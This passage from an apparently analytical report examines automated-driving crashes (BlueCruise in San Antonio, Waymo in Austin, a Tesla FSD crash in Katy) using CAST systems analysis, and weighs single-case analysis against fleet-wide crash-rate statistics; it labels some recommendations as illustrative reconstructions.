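In San Antonio, brief glances at the road kept resetting the driver monitoring in Ford's BlueCruise. In Austin, a Waymo car passed a school bus that was loading after a remote agent gave the car a wrong answer about the bus. The table gives a weak and a strong recommendation for each finding. All four recommendations are reconstructions with illustrative numbers, although the NTSB has asked Ford for monitoring that adds up short glances.

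| | BlueCruise in San Antonio | Waymo in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| Weak recommendation | Remind drivers to watch the road | Remind remote agents to look carefully for school buses |
| Strong recommendation | After a second alert within 30 seconds, slow the car until the driver has looked at the road for two seconds without a break | Keep the car stopped until its sensors show that the bus has finished loading, or two agents separately confirm from live video that it is safe to go |
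| Controller | Ford's engineers, who can change the monitoring software | Waymo's engineers, who decide what an agent's answer can make the car do |
| Safety constraint | The car does not hold highway speed while the driver keeps looking away | The car does not pass a school bus that is loading |
| Feedback | Time spent looking away after an alert, and rear-end collisions while slowing, per 1,000 hours of use | Wrong releases found by video review, and minutes spent blocking traffic, per 1,000 stops for school buses |

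The weak recommendations leave the control loops unchanged. Two alerts had already reminded the San Antonio driver in the 30 seconds before the crash. Ford could write to every owner and report the recommendation as complete without learning whether drivers now watched the road.

The stronger rule might not have prevented the crash, but it would probably have made it less severe. The second alert came 8 seconds before the impact. Suppose the driver did not look at the road for two full seconds after that alert, and that three seconds after it the car began to slow gently, by 2 metres per second every second. The car would have hit the stopped Honda at about 46 mph instead of 74, with about 40% of the kinetic energy. The driver might also have looked up when he felt the car slow.

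In the Austin case, nobody has established why the agent gave the wrong answer. A reminder might help if the agent was careless, but not if the image was poor or the query was confusing. Requiring a second opinion would give some protection in all these cases, because one person's mistake could no longer release the car. Two agents who see the same poor image could still make the same mistake, so Waymo would also need to review the video afterwards.

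Strong recommendations can create new hazards, which the feedback also has to cover. A car that slows on a fast road at night may be hit from behind. Using two agents for each school-bus query adds to the workload of a group that fell behind during the San Francisco blackout. The analyst should also decide in advance what result would count as failure and who outside the company will receive the figures.

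### Checks on a finished analysis

A reader can test an analysis without repeating it. Each fault in the table has a sign that is visible in the finished document.

| Question | Sign of a fault |
|---|---|
| Does the analysis stop at the driver or the software? | Every recommendation concerns drivers or code, and the decisions of managers and regulators appear only as background |
| Does it explain why each action seemed reasonable at the time? | The explanation only renames the action ("he was inattentive", "the safety culture was poor") |
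| Are the links in the control structure documented? | Lines have no log, manual or interview behind them, and assumed links look the same as known ones |
| Could it have found a controller adequate? | Every controller turns out to have failed, and the analyst never mentions evidence that would have cleared one |
| Is hindsight doing the work? | "Should have" appears often, and the argument relies on facts that nobody had before the crash |

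Ergin's analysis of the Williston crash has the first fault because it ends by recommending better information for drivers. An analysis of the Cruise dragging incident would have the same fault if it recommended only a better way to classify impacts, even if it blamed no individual.

Analysts should explain the actions of companies as carefully as those of drivers. Banks and colleagues did not do this for Tesla's designers. To explain a designer's decision, an analyst needs to know what test results, deadlines and complaints the designer had at the time. Without that evidence, it is better to leave the explanation open than to write "the company put profit first".

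The control structure for Williston labels the process models that were inferred, so readers can give them less weight. A diagram of the Cruise crash would fail this check if it gave the remote staff a stop button without labeling the button as an assumption.

Reviewers can easily overlook whether the analysis could have cleared anyone. CAST directs analysts to look for flaws at every level, and those who look hard enough will usually find some. The NTSB's Williston investigation did clear the road's design, partly by using a sight-distance guideline that predated the crash. There is often no comparable standard for judging driving software or regulators, so the analyst has to write one, preferably before reading the evidence.

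An analyst can check a recommendation for hindsight by removing the details of the crash and seeing whether it still makes sense. "Cruise should have predicted that the pedestrian would land in front of its car" depends on knowing what happened, but an engineer could have proposed "The car should slow down when a collision occurs in the next lane" years before the crash.

### The objection that the driver is responsible

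Drivers are responsible for supervising a Level 2 system, so critics may see a systems analysis as an elaborate excuse for those who don't. A crash in Katy, Texas, is a good test of this objection because the driver did much more than fail to pay attention.

On the evening of 19 June 2026, a Tesla Model 3 left a residential street and crashed into a house, killing Martha Avila, 76, who was inside. According to the preliminary findings in the NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), the driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (FSD) and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator to 100%. The car was travelling at more than 70 mph in a 30 mph zone.

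KPRC's *Driver charged with manslaughter after Tesla crashes into Katy area home* (2026) and Fox 26 Houston's *Records claim Katy Tesla crash suspect overrode 'self-driving' mode before fatal incident* give more detail from court records.

- FSD slowed the car almost to a stop, and the driver pressed the accelerator to speed it up.
- Moments later, FSD signalled left and the steering wheel began to turn left. The driver pressed the accelerator again, the wheel turned right, and the car continued towards the house.
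- The accelerator reached 100% within six seconds and the car reached 73 mph. Investigators found no sign of braking in the last minute.

Investigators also found no stuck pedal, floor-mat interference or mechanical fault. The driver told first responders that he had passed out. Medical tests showed no evidence of a seizure, stroke or heart attack.

On the evidence so far, including the accelerator data, the car's speed came from the driver pressing the pedal, so an analyst should not list "FSD accelerates towards a house" as an unsafe control action. The same pedal input would have produced much the same speed in a car with no automation. In the Mountain View crash, by contrast, the software steered towards the barrier and accelerated while the driver did nothing.

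The data do not settle what the automation was doing. Saying that the driver "overrode" it may wrongly suggest that it was off. Marquette University Law School's legal commentary *Updates on the Latest High-Profile Tesla Crash* explains that in the Key Largo crash, pressing the accelerator overrode Autopilot's speed control but left automatic steering, emergency braking and collision warnings active. The commentary leaves open whether FSD works the same way. Electrek's *Tesla driver charged with manslaughter in Katy crash* states that FSD keeps steering when the driver presses the accelerator, and that it did so at Katy until the driver cancelled the turn. The court records, as reported, do not establish whether the driver turned the wheel to the right or the software changed its path because the car was going too fast to turn. Steering data should show which happened.

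It is also unclear whether the car detected the end of the road, and whether it warned the driver or tried to brake. Marquette University Law School's *Yet Another Fatal "Autopilot" Crash* notes that the Key Largo car detected that it was leaving the drivable area but did not alert the driver or brake. A reader, Nkozi Knight, replied that pressing the accelerator fully is "active human control" and that questions about emergency braking are secondary. That order is reasonable for assigning blame, but a limit on acceleration towards a building might do more than a prosecution to prevent the next crash, especially if the driver pressed the wrong pedal or was barely conscious.

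Nobody has established why the driver pressed the accelerator so hard. Investigators found that he had used his phone weeks earlier to search for phrases such as "tesla fsd too timid". The searches help explain why he would hurry the car away from a stop, but not why he would accelerate towards a house without braking. Tesla's head of self-driving said the pedal was still down after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe of fatal Tesla crash into Texas home* (2026). That could fit recklessness, a pedal mistake or a loss of consciousness. Electrek favours the explanation that he panicked and pressed the wrong pedal, but this is speculation.

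One systems explanation, reconstructed for this report, is that FSD's cautious driving gave the driver a reason to keep his foot on the accelerator while leaving the steering to the car. His earlier press of the pedal supports this a little. The explanation would be much weaker if the data showed he had also taken over the steering.

The Next Web's *The driver who crashed a Tesla into a Texas home* reported that the NTSB had found that the driver, not FSD, caused the crash, and that this finding cleared the software. The NTSB had said neither, and was still determining the probable cause. Tesla's account of the pedal data has held up so far, but the Avila family's lawyers want to analyse the data themselves.

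Prosecutors have charged the driver with manslaughter, and he had entered no plea by mid-July, according to ABC News' *Driver in deadly Tesla crash pressed accelerator to 100% before hitting house* (2026). Avila's family is suing both him and Tesla. A court can hold both a driver and Tesla responsible, as the Key Largo jury did. Analysts use CAST to find what would prevent a similar death, not to decide what the driver deserves, so it does not compete with these proceedings.

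The driver's action is enough to explain a crash if it would have done the same harm in a car without automation, the automation did not encourage it, and no other controller had a practical way to limit the harm. In the Katy crash, the first condition is probably met, but the evidence on the other two is incomplete.

### The objection that single crashes mislead

If robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers, detailed studies of their worst failures could make a beneficial technology look dangerous. The evidence is strong that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers.

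In *Rise of the machines*, a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same urban areas from 2021 to 2024. Robotaxi companies report many minor crashes that ordinary drivers would not. The researchers therefore read the narratives of 736 crashes involving Level 4 cars from several companies and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They counted doubtful cases as reportable.

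Waymo had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles, while human drivers had 4.06 per million. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. It was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 3% higher in Austin, though the Austin figure is based on just two crashes. Waymo drove proportionally more in some cities than human drivers did, which could distort the total, but weighting the human rates by Waymo's mileage in each city still gives a reduction of about 67%.

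Waymo publishes its own comparison with human drivers, covering 271.3 million miles up to June 2026. It reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles against a human benchmark of 3.77, a reduction of 82%. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the reduction is 95%, and the published figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury crash rate to allow for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%.

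Waymo has an interest in the result, but it publishes the data so others can check them. It also cites a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers. The agreement between methods is reassuring, although both crash-rate studies rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports.

These comparisons have several limits.

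- They cover one company, and the two crash-rate studies exclude freeways. Other operators do not publish enough mileage for a similar study.
- Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths alone.
- Waymo's figures combine many software releases, so a good average does not show that the latest release is safe.
- Many of the cars were empty, and an empty car has nobody aboard to injure.

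In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) estimated the effect of empty cars by comparing the outcomes of crashes, which requires no mileage data. Injuries occurred in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of human drivers' crashes. When the driverless car was occupied, the share was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap. Because this figure concerns the severity of crashes, it cannot simply be subtracted from Waymo's reduction in injuries per mile. Waymo points out that airbag deployments, which it says do not depend on whether anyone is aboard, also fell by 82%.

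Jang also found a weakness in company-written narratives. From these narratives, a language model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. Teoh and colleagues relied on narratives too, so their finding that Waymo rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often deserves some caution, especially as it is based on two crashes. But Jang reached a similar conclusion from the recorded contact points. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars struck another vehicle about once for every eight times they were struck.

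Koopman argues in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that such figures should include crashes that were not the robotaxi's fault. For example, a robotaxi that brakes so abruptly that other drivers keep hitting it from behind might injure twice as many people without ever being at fault. Both crash-rate studies count crashes regardless of fault. In Waymo's own data, the reduction in injury crashes is 48% between vehicles travelling one behind the other, compared with 96% at junctions, so rear-end crashes are a sensible place to look for further improvements.

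A case analysis can reveal hazards that crash rates do not capture. Waymo's cars illegally passed school buses without hitting anyone, so those events did not add to its injury rate. Neither did the blocked ambulance in Austin. A case analysis can also identify which controller could remove the hazard, whereas a crash rate only measures how often harm occurs. Teoh and colleagues say that a lower crash rate than humans does not make a deployment "safe", since the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers.

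But no number of case analyses can show whether a fleet prevents more injuries than it causes. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,024. If that comparison is roughly right, taking every Waymo off the road because of the school-bus fault could have led to more injuries than it prevented. Keeping the cars away from schools at certain hours would have addressed the hazard while losing much less of any safety benefit.
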